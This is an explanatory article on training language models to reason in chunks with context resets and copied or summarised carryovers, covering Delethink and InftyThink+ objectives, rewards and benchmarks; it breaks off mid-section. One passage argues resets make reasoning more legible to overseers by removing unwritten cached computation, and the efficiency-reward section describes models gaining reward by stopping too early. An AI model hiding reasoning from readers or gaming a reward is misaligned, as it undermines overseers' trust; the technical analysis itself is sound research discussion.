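# Reinforcement learning of chunked reasoning with context resets and a written carryover

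## Why wipe a reasoning model's context while it thinks?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the working can run to tens of thousands of words. Ordinarily, all of that text stays in the model's context, the text it can draw on, until it finishes. This is called LongCoT, short for "long chain of thought". Since 2025, several research groups have instead trained models to reason in bounded stretches called chunks. After each chunk, the software clears the context, which is called a context reset, and starts the next chunk from a fresh prompt. That prompt contains the question and a limited piece of text from the earlier reasoning, called the carryover. The cycle repeats until the model answers or reaches a cap on the number of chunks.

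The main methods that wipe a model's context while it reasons are Delethink, InftyThink, its successor InftyThink+, and Reasoning Cache. Deleting a model's working partway through a problem sometimes hurts its performance, but the argument for doing it is based on how these models store and reuse what they have written.

### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

A language model handles text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. It writes one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and appends it. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It helps because each written step becomes input for the next.

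Attention lets a language model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes every token through a stack of layers. In each attention layer, it computes three lists of numbers for the token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and uses those weights to mix the earlier values into the new token's representation. The keys and values of old tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again.

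In each layer, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which means 999 comparisons for the thousandth token and 9,999 for the ten-thousandth. Writing *n* tokens therefore takes roughly *n*²/2 comparisons per layer, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many.

The KV cache can also contain results that appear nowhere in the text, because above the first layer, a token's key and value come from a representation that already mixes in earlier tokens. For example, a model that has just written "37 × 48" may hold part of the product in its activations (the numbers it computes internally) before writing any of its digits.

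### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Models learn to make good use of long chains of thought largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes RLVR as a loop that samples several answers to each question, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and repeats. "Verifiable" means that a program can check the answers, in mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one.

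Work on chunked reasoning usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm, PPO, that needs less compute. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question as the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a learned reward model. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced that model with fixed rules that check the answer and its format.

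For each question the algorithm samples a group of answers, gives each a reward, and converts the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes sixteen answers, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, and four are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token gets its answer's advantage, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable.

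A clipping rule keeps any single update small. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and A its advantage. The algorithm maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

so a token earns no further credit once its probability has moved by more than the fraction ε in the favoured direction. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. If all sixteen answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. For that reason, Lambert notes, many developers keep only training questions that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

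Apart from the format check, the reward depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without worked examples and left the content of its reasoning unconstrained. Its responses grew steadily longer as its accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy and length both jumped when the developers doubled the maximum response length partway through training, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Training of this kind therefore tends to produce long reasoning, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a reader can follow it.

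### LongCoT as an environment

Lambert illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is close to the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. The environment is everything that determines the next state, here the room and the physics of how it warms and cools.

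For a reasoning model the policy is the model itself. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, the paper that introduced Delethink, spell out the rest for LongCoT. The state is the question plus every token written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment does nothing except append the action to the state:

- state at step *t* = question + token 1 + … + token *t* − 1
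- state at step *t* + 1 = state at step *t* + token *t*

Lambert's book mostly treats a whole response as a single action. This simplification is convenient for training on human preferences, but it obscures how the state grows during a response. When each token is treated as an action instead, every action in LongCoT adds one token to the state, and only the context window limits the state's size.

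A process is Markovian when its future depends on its past only through the current state. LongCoT meets that definition trivially, because its current state contains the whole past. Aghajohari and colleagues are interested in a Markovian process whose state stays small. They point out that the environment is a design choice, though it is so familiar that most papers don't state it. A developer can keep the model and the learning algorithm and change only the environment, adding context resets that replace the long state with a short one at certain points.

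### Cost and context limits

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives three practical reasons for limiting how much text a model keeps in context while it reasons. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context length. The context window has a fixed size, so a problem that needs more reasoning than fits goes unanswered, however much computing power is available. And models often make poor use of material far back in a long context, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

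Attention compute grows with the square of context length, so one context of 30,000 tokens needs three times as much as three separate contexts of 10,000, before counting the compute needed to read each carryover. Long contexts also take more memory. Aghajohari and colleagues report that for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, the KV cache of a million-token chain of thought would fill the memory of an H100, a data-centre processor. Training multiplies these demands, since each step of *DeepSeek-R1*'s reinforcement learning needed 512 complete answers. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) add in *Reasoning Cache* that when responses get very long, reinforcement learning becomes less effective as well as more compute-intensive.

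The evidence for the third reason is thinner. Yan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with limits from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and counted how often it finished. Some AIME problems stayed unfinished even at the highest limit, and raising the limit from 48,000 to 64,000 tokens made almost no difference. They take this as a sign of "lost in the middle". It may be, but the recommended maximum for that model is about 32,000 tokens, and a model running well past the length its developers prepared it for could loop without finishing for that reason alone.

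Developers have tried to shorten reasoning by rewarding shorter correct answers, stopping early, and pruning the text. These methods save computation, but they give up some of the long reasoning that reinforcement learning produced, and computation still grows with the square of whatever length remains. Resets limit the length of the context without limiting the total length of the reasoning.

### Working that a reader can see

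Another argument for resets is legibility. A reader of a LongCoT trace sees only the text, while the model also has the KV cache. A late step can therefore use a result that the model computed thousands of tokens earlier and never wrote down, leaving the reader with a gap or, worse, a plausible sentence in place of the real step.

A reset prevents the model from using the activations from its earlier reasoning. The software clears the KV cache, and the model computes new keys and values for the question and the carryover from the new prompt alone, even where the carryover repeats earlier words exactly. As Aghajohari and colleagues point out, the carried text must therefore contain whatever the next chunk needs from the earlier reasoning.

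Limiting how far back attention reaches does not have the same effect as wiping the context. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to perhaps the last few thousand tokens. But the model computed the keys and values of those tokens while older ones were still in range, so information it never wrote down can still pass from token to token.

This second argument is an inference from how resets work. The papers on Delethink, InftyThink+ and Reasoning Cache present resets as a way to save compute and extend reasoning, not to make models easier to oversee. The argument is also limited, because the KV cache still works as usual within a chunk, and text can carry more information than a reader gets from it.

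### Tail and summary carryovers

Methods differ over what text should survive. A tail carryover copies the last *m* tokens of the previous chunk word for word, as Delethink does. A summary carryover is a separate text that the model writes about its progress, as in InftyThink, InftyThink+ and Reasoning Cache. (The "cache" in that last name is this summary, and has nothing to do with the KV cache.)

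For example, a model could solve 37 × 48 + 56 × 29 − 1,000 in three very short chunks, with a tail of eleven words and symbols.

| Chunk | What the model writes | Tail carryover | Summary carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 × 48 is 37 × 50 minus 37 × 2. That is 1,850 − 74 = 1,776. Next I need 56 × 29. | 1,850 − 74 = 1,776. Next I need 56 × 29. | 37 × 48 = 1,776. Still to do: 56 × 29, add, subtract 1,000. |
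| 2 | 56 × 29 is 56 × 30 minus 56. That is 1,680 − 56 = 1,624. Next I add the two products. | 1,680 − 56 = 1,624. Next I add the two products. | 37 × 48 = 1,776 and 56 × 29 = 1,624. Still to do: add, subtract 1,000. |
| 3 | 1,776 + 1,624 = 3,400. Then 3,400 − 1,000 = 2,400. | None: the model has answered. | None: the model has answered. |

The third chunk can go as the table shows if the model carries over the summary, but not if it carries over the tail, because 1,776 was in the first chunk and the last words of the second do not repeat it. The question is still in the prompt, so the model can recover the number by calculating 37 × 48 a second time. If it had ended the second chunk with "Next I add 1,776 and 1,624", the tail would have been enough. Reinforcement learning can teach that habit, since attempts that lose a needed number will fail more often and get a negative advantage.

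A summary can misstate the chunk's results, unlike a tail, which is copied verbatim. If the model mistakenly writes 1,767 in its summary, the next chunk starts with the wrong number and without the working that would expose it. Writing the summary also takes extra tokens. Real carryovers are far longer than these examples. Delethink's main configuration carries about 4,000 tokens, and the summaries in Reasoning Cache run to a paragraph or two.

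### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in the results:

- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong US high-school students, with thirty problems a year and whole-number answers.
- **HMMT**, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is another high-school contest. It has a February and a November round, so two "HMMT 2025" scores may refer to different problems.
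- **MATH500** is a set of 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics, and is much easier for these models than AIME.
- **GPQA-Diamond** consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level. For a model whose reinforcement learning used only mathematics, it tests whether the gains carry over.

Most of the models trained with resets are small, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, so their scores are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence of what the best systems can do.

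Most results are avg@*k* scores. The evaluator samples *k* independent answers to each problem and averages the share that are correct over all problems. The score estimates how likely a single attempt is to succeed, with no voting among attempts. Yan and colleagues use *k* = 32, and Aghajohari and colleagues use 128. Aghajohari and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/(*Qk*), where *p* is the accuracy and *Q* the number of problems, so halving *k* doubles the variance. When they resampled one model's answers to AIME 2025, avg@16 scores varied by several percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two similar methods. A larger *k* reduces that noise, but the test still has only thirty problems, each worth 3.3 points.

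## How does Delethink run and train chunked reasoning?

Delethink changes only the environment of LongCoT training, and three numbers define the new one:

- *C* is the largest number of reasoning tokens the context can hold at once, not counting the question.
- *m* is the number of tokens that the software copies across a reset.
- *I* is the iteration cap, the largest number of chunks allowed for one problem.

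In their main experiment, Aghajohari and colleagues set *C* to 8,192 tokens, *m* to half of that, and *I* to 5.

### From one chunk to the next

The first chunk is ordinary reasoning. The model reads the question and writes until it either produces the end token, which closes a response, or reaches *C* tokens. If it produces the end token, the attempt is over and no reset takes place. Otherwise the software does the following:

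1. It stops the model and clears the context.
2. It builds a new prompt from the question and the last *m* tokens of the chunk that has just ended.
3. It lets the model write up to *C* − *m* new tokens, so that copied and new text together come to at most *C*.
4. It repeats these steps until the model produces the end token or has used *I* chunks.

The resulting series of prompts and chunks is a Delethink trace. A trace that reaches the cap without a correct answer earns no reward.

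The software resets the context based on token count, regardless of content, so a reset can interrupt the model anywhere. One trace that Aghajohari and colleagues print seems to break in the middle of an equation. The old chunk stops after "A = (2x + 3y + 4z + 1)O" and the new one continues with the remaining terms, "− 2xB − 3yC − 4zD". The model can carry on because the software places the copied tokens inside the model's own unfinished response and adds no message about the missing text. The copying rule doesn't identify which information is essential, although Yan and colleagues describe Delethink as "preserving essential state information".

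### The first hundred tokens

After the first chunk, Delethink's sample code attaches the first 100 tokens of the model's reasoning to the question and keeps them there for the rest of the trace. The basic description leaves this step out. Every later prompt therefore contains the question, those 100 tokens, and the last *m* tokens of the previous chunk. Nothing marks the gap between the two pieces of reasoning, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

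Aghajohari and colleagues keep the opening because, according to a footnote, it may contain planning tokens. A model that begins by choosing an approach would otherwise lose that choice at the first reset. In the two traces printed in the conference version of the paper, however, the opening is mostly a restatement of the problem and a promise to work through it step by step. Neither version of the paper compares runs with and without these tokens, so their effect is unknown. They are a small exception to the rule that only the question and the tail survive a reset.

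### Why the model must read the copied tokens again

After a reset, the model must recompute keys and values even for the tokens it carries over. The old ones contain information from the deleted text, so reusing them would let that text influence the next chunk. The old keys also depend on each token's position, and a token that was about 8,000 places into the reasoning is now about 4,000 places in.

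Re-encoding the carryover at each boundary takes on the order of *m*² attention comparisons. The model can process all the copied tokens in parallel, which is much faster than writing them one at a time. The amount of computation per reset stays the same however long the trace becomes.

### The changed transition rule

Delethink's environment follows the LongCoT rule inside a chunk and a different one at a boundary:

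- inside a chunk: next state = state + new token
- at a boundary: next state = question + last *m* tokens of the state + new token

Neither step involves chance, so the model's choice of tokens is still the only source of randomness. The state never grows beyond the question plus *C* tokens (and the 100 opening tokens), however many chunks the model writes, so it is the small Markovian state that Aghajohari and colleagues wanted.

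The model cannot see how many chunks it has already used, even though this number affects the outcome. The prompt for the third chunk has the same form as the prompt for the fifth, although the software will cut the trace off after the fifth.

The transition rule and the sample code also differ slightly. The rule takes the last *m* tokens of the whole state, including text the software had copied in earlier, while the code takes them only from what the model wrote in the latest chunk. The results are identical when *m* is at most half of *C*, as it is in all the training runs.

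### The thinking budget

The first chunk can contribute *C* tokens and each of the remaining *I* − 1 chunks can contribute *C* − *m*, so the thinking budget, the largest total number of reasoning tokens, is

*C* + (*I* − 1)(*C* − *m*)

With *C* = 8K, *m* = 4K and *I* = 5, that comes to 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K tokens. Raising the cap to 23 chunks gives 8K + 22 × 4K = 96K tokens with the same context size. A full five-chunk trace looks like this in exact numbers:

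| Chunk | Tokens copied into the prompt | New tokens | Total written so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| 2 | 4,096 (second half of chunk 1) | 4,096 | 12,288 |
| 3 | 4,096 (all of chunk 2) | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 4,096 (all of chunk 3) | 4,096 | 20,480 |
| 5 | 4,096 (all of chunk 4) | 4,096 | 24,576 |

From the second chunk on, copied text makes up half of the reasoning in a full context. Aghajohari and colleagues call this a "short carryover", which is fair compared with a 96K trace but not with an 8K context. They estimate that 8K tokens fill nearly twenty textbook pages, so the model starts each new chunk with about ten pages of its earlier work. These pages are an exact copy of the last 4,096 tokens, including any false starts and repeated checks, rather than a summary.

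The table also shows that only the first reset removes text the model has just written. Each later reset keeps everything from the latest chunk and deletes the older text carried into that chunk. A result written in chunk 2 is therefore available throughout chunk 3 but gone in chunk 4, unless the model repeats it during chunk 3. To keep a result for longer, the model has to restate it about once per chunk.

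### From one final reward to every token

Reinforcement learning usually treats a response as one continuous text, but a Delethink trace is a series of texts with different prompts. Aghajohari and colleagues rederive the training objective for this case and get almost the same formula.

The aim is to raise the expected reward, the average of *R*(trace) over questions and sampled traces. The model's parameters affect this average only by making some traces more likely than others. A standard identity, known as REINFORCE, turns that fact into something a developer can estimate from samples:

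gradient of expected reward = average of [*R*(trace) × gradient of log-probability(trace)]

In words, the update raises the log-probability of each sampled trace in proportion to its reward.

The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens the model chose, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log-probability(trace) = sum over chunks of [sum over tokens of log-probability(token, given its chunk's prompt and the earlier tokens of that chunk)]

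The resets add no terms to the sum, because the software builds each new prompt by a fixed rule. Copied tokens enter the sum only once, in the chunk where the model wrote them, because in the new chunk they are part of the prompt.

The training software must compute each token's probability from the context the model had when it wrote that token. Joining the chunks into one long text would give the wrong probabilities because it would restore words that the reset had removed. *Glasseek* (2026) is a recipe for training web-search agents in which the software also shortens the context partway through. It records the actual contexts and holds them fixed during the update.

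The next step replaces the raw reward with the trace's GRPO advantage, which every token of the trace shares, whichever chunk it is in.

Adding the usual clipping rule and dividing by the trace's length gives the objective that training maximises:

average over traces of [(1 ÷ *ℓ*) × sum over chunks of (sum over tokens of min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*))]

Here *A* and *ρ* are the advantage and the probability ratio from GRPO, and *ℓ* is the total number of tokens the model wrote across all chunks. Aghajohari and colleagues turn off the optional penalty for drifting from a reference model. They note that clipping and dividing by length introduce some bias, so the result is no longer the exact gradient of expected reward. Ordinary GRPO training has the same bias.

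### Why the divisor is the length of the whole trace

Averaging the loss within each chunk, as if it were a separate training example, would distort the training by giving tokens in shorter chunks more weight. In a five-chunk trace that ends 500 tokens into its last chunk, a token in the last chunk would have a weight of 1/500 and a token in the first chunk a weight of 1/8,192, about sixteen times less, although both contributed to the same answer. Dividing by the trace's total length gives both a weight of 1/20,980.

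Chunk-by-chunk averaging would also give a trace more influence for having more chunks. *Traverse* (2026), another paper on search agents with context resets, warns about this effect. If one of eight traces had five chunks and the other seven had one each, the long trace would supply five of the twelve training examples, or 42%, instead of an equal share of 12.5%. *Glasseek* describes both distortions and corrects them by adjusting the advantage, so that the original attempt remains the unit of averaging.

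Dividing by the total length also means that a wrong trace twice as long gets half the penalty per token, so training discourages long failures less strongly. The LongCoT training that Aghajohari and colleagues use for comparison also averages over each response's length, so the effect doesn't favour either method.

### How text near a boundary gets credit

The reward has no term for the carryover, and the formula is the same for tokens just before a boundary as for any others. Training makes text that helps the next chunk more likely only because such text tends to occur in traces that earn higher rewards.

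Suppose a model needs a number it worked out earlier, and it succeeds 60% of the time when the carryover contains the number and 40% when it doesn't. If half the traces in its group are right, a right trace has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. The tokens that restate the number then get an average advantage of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2, while traces that leave it out average −0.2. Over many traces, the model becomes more likely to restate such numbers.

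A single trace, though, gives a poor signal. In this example, two out of five traces with a good carryover still fail, and the update then makes the helpful sentence less likely. *ContextPilot* (2026), a method for agents that edit their own context, defines the credit for an intermediate state as the expected final reward given that state. The reward of one completed trace is an estimate of that credit that is correct on average but noisy, with a variance here of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. *ContextPilot* reduces the noise by averaging the rewards of several continuations sampled from the same state. Four continuations would cut the variance to 0.06.

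Delethink samples only one continuation from each carryover and relies on many traces to average out the noise. *Traverse* points out that sharing one advantage across a whole trace harms early segments most, since a failed attempt may contain sound early work and go wrong only at the end. Every Delethink carryover comes from a chunk before the last one, so the text that resets depend on is always further from the reward than the final chunk.

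Aghajohari and colleagues write that the model learns to place its state "near the end of each chunk". In their main configuration, this is necessary only in the first chunk, because the reset deletes the first half of that chunk. In later chunks, all the new text is carried over once, so a useful sentence can appear anywhere in it. The trained models may still favour the end, but the reward does not particularly encourage this.

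The final reward also affects how long the model reasons. An attempt that runs past the cap gets a reward of 0, which becomes a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group succeeds. Aghajohari and colleagues report that successful traces grew longer over training and overlong failures grew shorter, which they call budget awareness. Since the prompt doesn't include the number of chunks remaining, the model can estimate its progress only from the carried-over text.

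### The training runs

All the runs start from R1-Distill 1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already writes long chains of thought. Aghajohari and colleagues train all of its parameters on DeepScaleR, roughly 40,000 competition-level math problems with known answers. The model needs no examples of chunked reasoning beforehand, because it already does about as well in this format as in LongCoT.

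At each step, the software draws 128 problems and samples 8 traces for each, 1,024 in all, then updates the model twice. Training lasts 1,000 steps, or about a million traces and three passes through the problems. A program called Math-Verify checks the final answers and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The run fits on eight H100 processors.

Two choices keep the training stable. First, the clipping limits are uneven, so a token's probability can rise by up to 26% before the rule stops giving credit for further change, but can fall by only 20%. Aghajohari and colleagues tried several upper limits to keep the model from settling too early on a narrow range of wordings. Second, they correct for small differences between the probabilities that the text-generating software and the training software compute for the same token.

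The baseline model trains by LongCoT with one context of 24,576 tokens, the same budget as five Delethink chunks. Aghajohari and colleagues tuned the settings for LongCoT and then reused them for Delethink, so any advantage from tuning should go to the baseline. They chose Delethink's 8K context separately, because it worked best on the untrained model with a 24K budget.

Other runs vary the context size or the budget. The iteration caps for the two smaller contexts follow from the budget formula.

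| Run | *C* | *m* | *I* | Thinking budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 8K | 4K | 5 | 24K |
| Smaller context | 4K | 2K | 11 | 24K |
| Smallest context | 2K | 1K | 23 | 24K |
| Long budget | 8K | 4K | 23 | 96K |

The 96K run continues from the main run's 24K checkpoint for 150 more steps, using the same settings but harder problems from the OpenMath dataset. Any improvement over the 24K model could therefore come from the larger budget, the harder problems or the extra training.

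### The preprint and the ICLR version

The October 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, describe the same algorithm but present it differently. The preprint introduces Delethink as a reinforcement learning environment, starting with the state and the transition rule, and attributes the model's ability to write a usable carryover to training.

In the ICLR abstract, Aghajohari and colleagues instead call Delethink a "thinking algorithm". The paper first describes Delethink Inference (called Delethink tracing in the preprint), which means running a model in chunks, whether or not it was trained that way. It then presents training as a way to improve a model that can already reason in this format. The ICLR version omits the formal transition rule and shortens the derivation of the objective. Its abstract also claims only that the trained model reaches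 "the same benchmark performance" as LongCoT, whereas the preprint described it as "matching or surpassing" LongCoT.

The order in the ICLR version fits the evidence better. Both versions report that at the start of training, the model is about as accurate when it reasons in chunks as when it reasons in one long context, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only source of its ability to continue after a reset.

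## How do InftyThink and InftyThink+ teach a model to summarise its own reasoning?

A summary carryover requires more of the model than a copied tail, which the model only has to continue after a reset. The model has to stop partway through a problem, summarise its progress, and later resume from that summary alone. Yan and colleagues first taught models to do this by imitation in InftyThink (March 2025), then added reinforcement learning in InftyThink+ (February 2026).

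### Cutting up existing solutions

InftyThink uses only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. Yan and colleagues made their examples from OpenR1-Math, a set of 220,000 mathematical solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in one growing context. They converted the solutions in three steps:

1. A program splits the reasoning at sentence or paragraph breaks and joins the pieces into segments of at most 4,000 tokens.
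2. A second language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes a summary for every segment except the last. Its prompt asks for a bulleted list of key steps and intermediate conclusions.
3. The program turns each segment into a separate training example, together with the summary before it and the summary after it.

This produces 333,000 examples, about 1.5 per solution. Just over half of the original solutions are shorter than 4,000 tokens and are not split, so the model also learns that an easy problem needs no summary.

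The summariser doesn't have to be large. When Yan and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter summariser with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the trained model's MATH500 score hardly changed. Its AIME 2024 score fell by 2.5 points, slightly more than the one or two points by which repeated training runs differed. Summarising a thousand samples took 0.2 GPU-hours instead of 6.4. Yan and colleagues conclude that the gain over ordinary training comes from the chunked format, not from extra knowledge that the larger model added to the summaries.

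### What the model reads and writes

The examples teach three kinds of chunk, which the InftyThink papers call rounds or iterations.

| Chunk | Prompt | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| First | Question | Reasoning, then a summary |
| Middle | Question and latest summary | More reasoning, then an updated summary |
| Last | Question and latest summary | More reasoning, then the final answer |

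Special markers enclose each summary so that the software can find it and copy it into the next prompt, where it comes after the question, at the start of the model's own response. The training loss covers only the reasoning and what follows it, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce the question or the copied summary.

In InftyThink and InftyThink+, the model decides when to end each chunk, whereas Delethink ends chunks by token count. The model closes its reasoning and either writes a summary, which triggers a reset, or gives a final answer, which ends the attempt. A model that answers in its first chunk has produced ordinary LongCoT. In tests, the software stops any attempt that reaches ten chunks.

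One printed attempt at an AIME 2024 problem shows how the format works. Aya walks 9 km and also spends *t* minutes in a coffee shop. The outing takes 4 hours at *s* km/h and 2 hours 24 minutes at *s* + 2, and the problem is to find how many minutes it takes at *s* + ½. After 4,307 tokens of reasoning, the model wrote a 274-token summary that included *s* = 2.5 and *t* = 24. It then only had to divide 9 km by 3 km/h and add 24 minutes, which gives 204 minutes.

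The same summary listed a second, wrong equation for *s*, which came from mixing hours with minutes, and noted that the correct method was still unclear. The model spent the next two chunks, about 8,200 tokens, trying to reconcile the two equations, and reached 204 only in the fourth chunk. All three summaries contained both correct values.

### Summaries based on visible text

InftyThink+ begins with a similar stage of supervised training, called the cold start. Yan and colleagues cut long solutions from another collection, OpenThoughts-114K, into segments of up to 6,000 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, writes summaries of up to 1,000 tokens. If a summary is too long, the software retries up to ten times and then drops the sample, which happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

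InftyThink+ mainly changes what the summariser sees. For the original InftyThink data, the summariser read every segment so far in full before writing each summary. But when the trained model reasons, it sees only the last summary and its current reasoning, so in its third chunk it has the second summary but not the first two segments. InftyThink+ therefore gives the summariser only the previous summary and the current segment.

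The change is meant to stop the model from inventing details. Suppose the first segment works out that 37 × 48 = 1,776, but the first summary leaves this out. The original summariser could still take 1,776 from the first segment and put it in the second summary. Training on that example would teach the model to write a number that appears in neither its prompt nor its current reasoning, so on a new problem it may make one up.

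Yan and colleagues argue for this change but don't compare the two kinds of data. The closest evidence is an experiment in the original paper, where accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 26.0% to 19.5% when the summariser saw only the latest segment and no earlier summary. Summaries evidently need to accumulate results, and InftyThink+ allows this by passing the previous summary along.

A related mismatch remains because the model that wrote the original solution still had the first two segments in its context when it wrote the third. The third segment may therefore use a result that the second summary omits, in which case the example teaches the model being trained to rely on a result that is not in its context.

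### What imitation leaves out

The original paper had already suggested reinforcement learning as a way to learn when and what to summarise. For InftyThink+, Yan and colleagues add a theoretical argument. They define the best summary *S* as the one that minimises

*I*(*S*; *R* | *Q*) − *β* × *I*(*S*; *A* | *Q*)

Here *Q* is the question, *R* is the reasoning so far, and *A* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Q*) measures how much *X* reveals about *Y* to someone who already knows *Q*. The first term penalises detail, the second favours information that bears on the outcome, and *β* sets the balance between them.

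Supervised training only brings the model's summaries closer to the summariser's. *A* does not appear in the loss, so nothing in the training favours the facts that lead to a right answer. The summariser may also leave out something the trained model needs, because models can differ in how much they can reconstruct.

That objection to pure imitation is sound, but the formula describes reinforcement learning only loosely. A summary full of contradictions carries plenty of information about *A*, since the attempt will probably fail, but it doesn't help the next chunk. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward instead favours summaries that lead to right answers, which is more useful. The reward has no term for summary length, so any habit of brevity has to come mainly from the cold start.

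### Reinforcement learning over whole attempts

For reinforcement learning, Yan and colleagues use GRPO with the same base model, problems, batch size and number of steps as Delethink's main run. They also train a second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 500 steps.

An attempt ends when the model gives a final answer, fails to write a readable summary, or reaches the iteration cap *φ*, which is 5 in the main runs. Each chunk can be up to 10,240 tokens long, so the thinking budget is about 50,000 tokens, compared with 30,720 for the LongCoT baseline.

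The task reward is 1 if the last chunk contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. Every chunk of the attempt receives this same reward, as in Delethink, so a first summary that helps a later chunk reach the right answer gets credit even though it doesn't contain the answer.

Delethink divides each attempt's loss by that attempt's length, whereas InftyThink+ adds up the loss over all the attempts in a group and divides by their total number of tokens. A failed attempt of 25,000 tokens therefore has five times the influence of a failed attempt of 5,000 in InftyThink+, but the same influence in Delethink. This removes the leniency towards long failures that Delethink's divisor causes.

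The paper gives two versions of the group mean that GRPO subtracts from each reward. The main text averages over attempts, and the appendix averages over chunks. If seven attempts succeed in one chunk each and one fails after five chunks, the mean reward is 7/8 (0.88) over attempts and 7/12 (0.58) over chunks. The appendix version has the same kind of bias that *Traverse* warns about, because it counts the long attempt five times.

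### Rewarding fewer chunks

In a second version of the training, Yan and colleagues add an efficiency reward for solving a problem in fewer chunks. For an attempt with *n* chunks it is

1 − ((*n* − 1) ÷ *φ*)²

With *φ* = 5, an attempt that takes one chunk gets the maximum of 1, one that takes three gets 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84, and one that takes five gets 1 − (4/5)² = 0.36.

The total reward is the task reward multiplied by the efficiency reward, so a wrong answer earns 0 however few chunks the model uses. If the two were added instead, a wrong answer would earn 1 after one chunk and 0.36 after five, and on problems it rarely solves, the model would get the most reward by stopping after one chunk.

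Even with multiplication, a model can sometimes gain by answering too early, and how often depends on the shape of the penalty. Yan and colleagues compared their quadratic formula with a linear and a logarithmic formula, which both fall faster at first. If *x* is (*n* − 1) ÷ *φ*, the linear reward is 1 − *x* and the logarithmic reward is 1 − log₂(1 + *x*).

| Chunks used | Quadratic | Linear | Logarithmic |
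|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time in one chunk and 50% of the time in three. Stopping after one chunk earns an average reward of 0.30 under all three formulas. Continuing to three earns 0.42 under the quadratic formula, 0.30 under the linear one and 0.26 under the logarithmic one, so only the quadratic formula gives a higher reward for the more accurate choice.

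The training runs largely matched this example. The number of chunks fell much faster under the linear and logarithmic rewards than under the quadratic one. The efficiency reward rose, but the share of right answers fell late in training. Near the end, accuracy in the linear run collapsed on MATH500 and both years of AIME, and the logarithmic run got clearly worse on AIME. Yan and colleagues conclude that too much pressure to be brief makes the model stop before it has reasoned enough. That is probably right, but the steepness of the penalty may not be the only cause, since the linear run collapsed more sharply even though the logarithmic penalty is steeper.

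The quadratic penalty is also stronger than it looks, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy problem are right, four in one chunk and four in three. The rewards are 1 and 0.84, with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The linear rewards, 1 and 0.6, give the same advantages. Even a small penalty therefore pushes the model hard towards fewer chunks on problems it always solves, and the choice of formula matters mainly on problems where some attempts fail.

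Neither version of the training includes a separate reward for correct formatting, which DeepSeek-AI used for *DeepSeek-R1*. The software can't build the next prompt without a readable summary, so a badly formatted chunk ends the attempt and usually earns no reward. Yan and colleagues argue that a format reward would therefore be largely redundant, and might lead the model to improve its formatting instead of its reasoning. Training without a format reward works only if the model already gets the format right most of the time when reinforcement learning begins.

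### Does the model need a cold start?

Yan and colleagues call the cold start "practically indispensable". They argue that without one, the model would rarely produce a well-formed summary, and the rewards would be too sparse and noisy to learn from.

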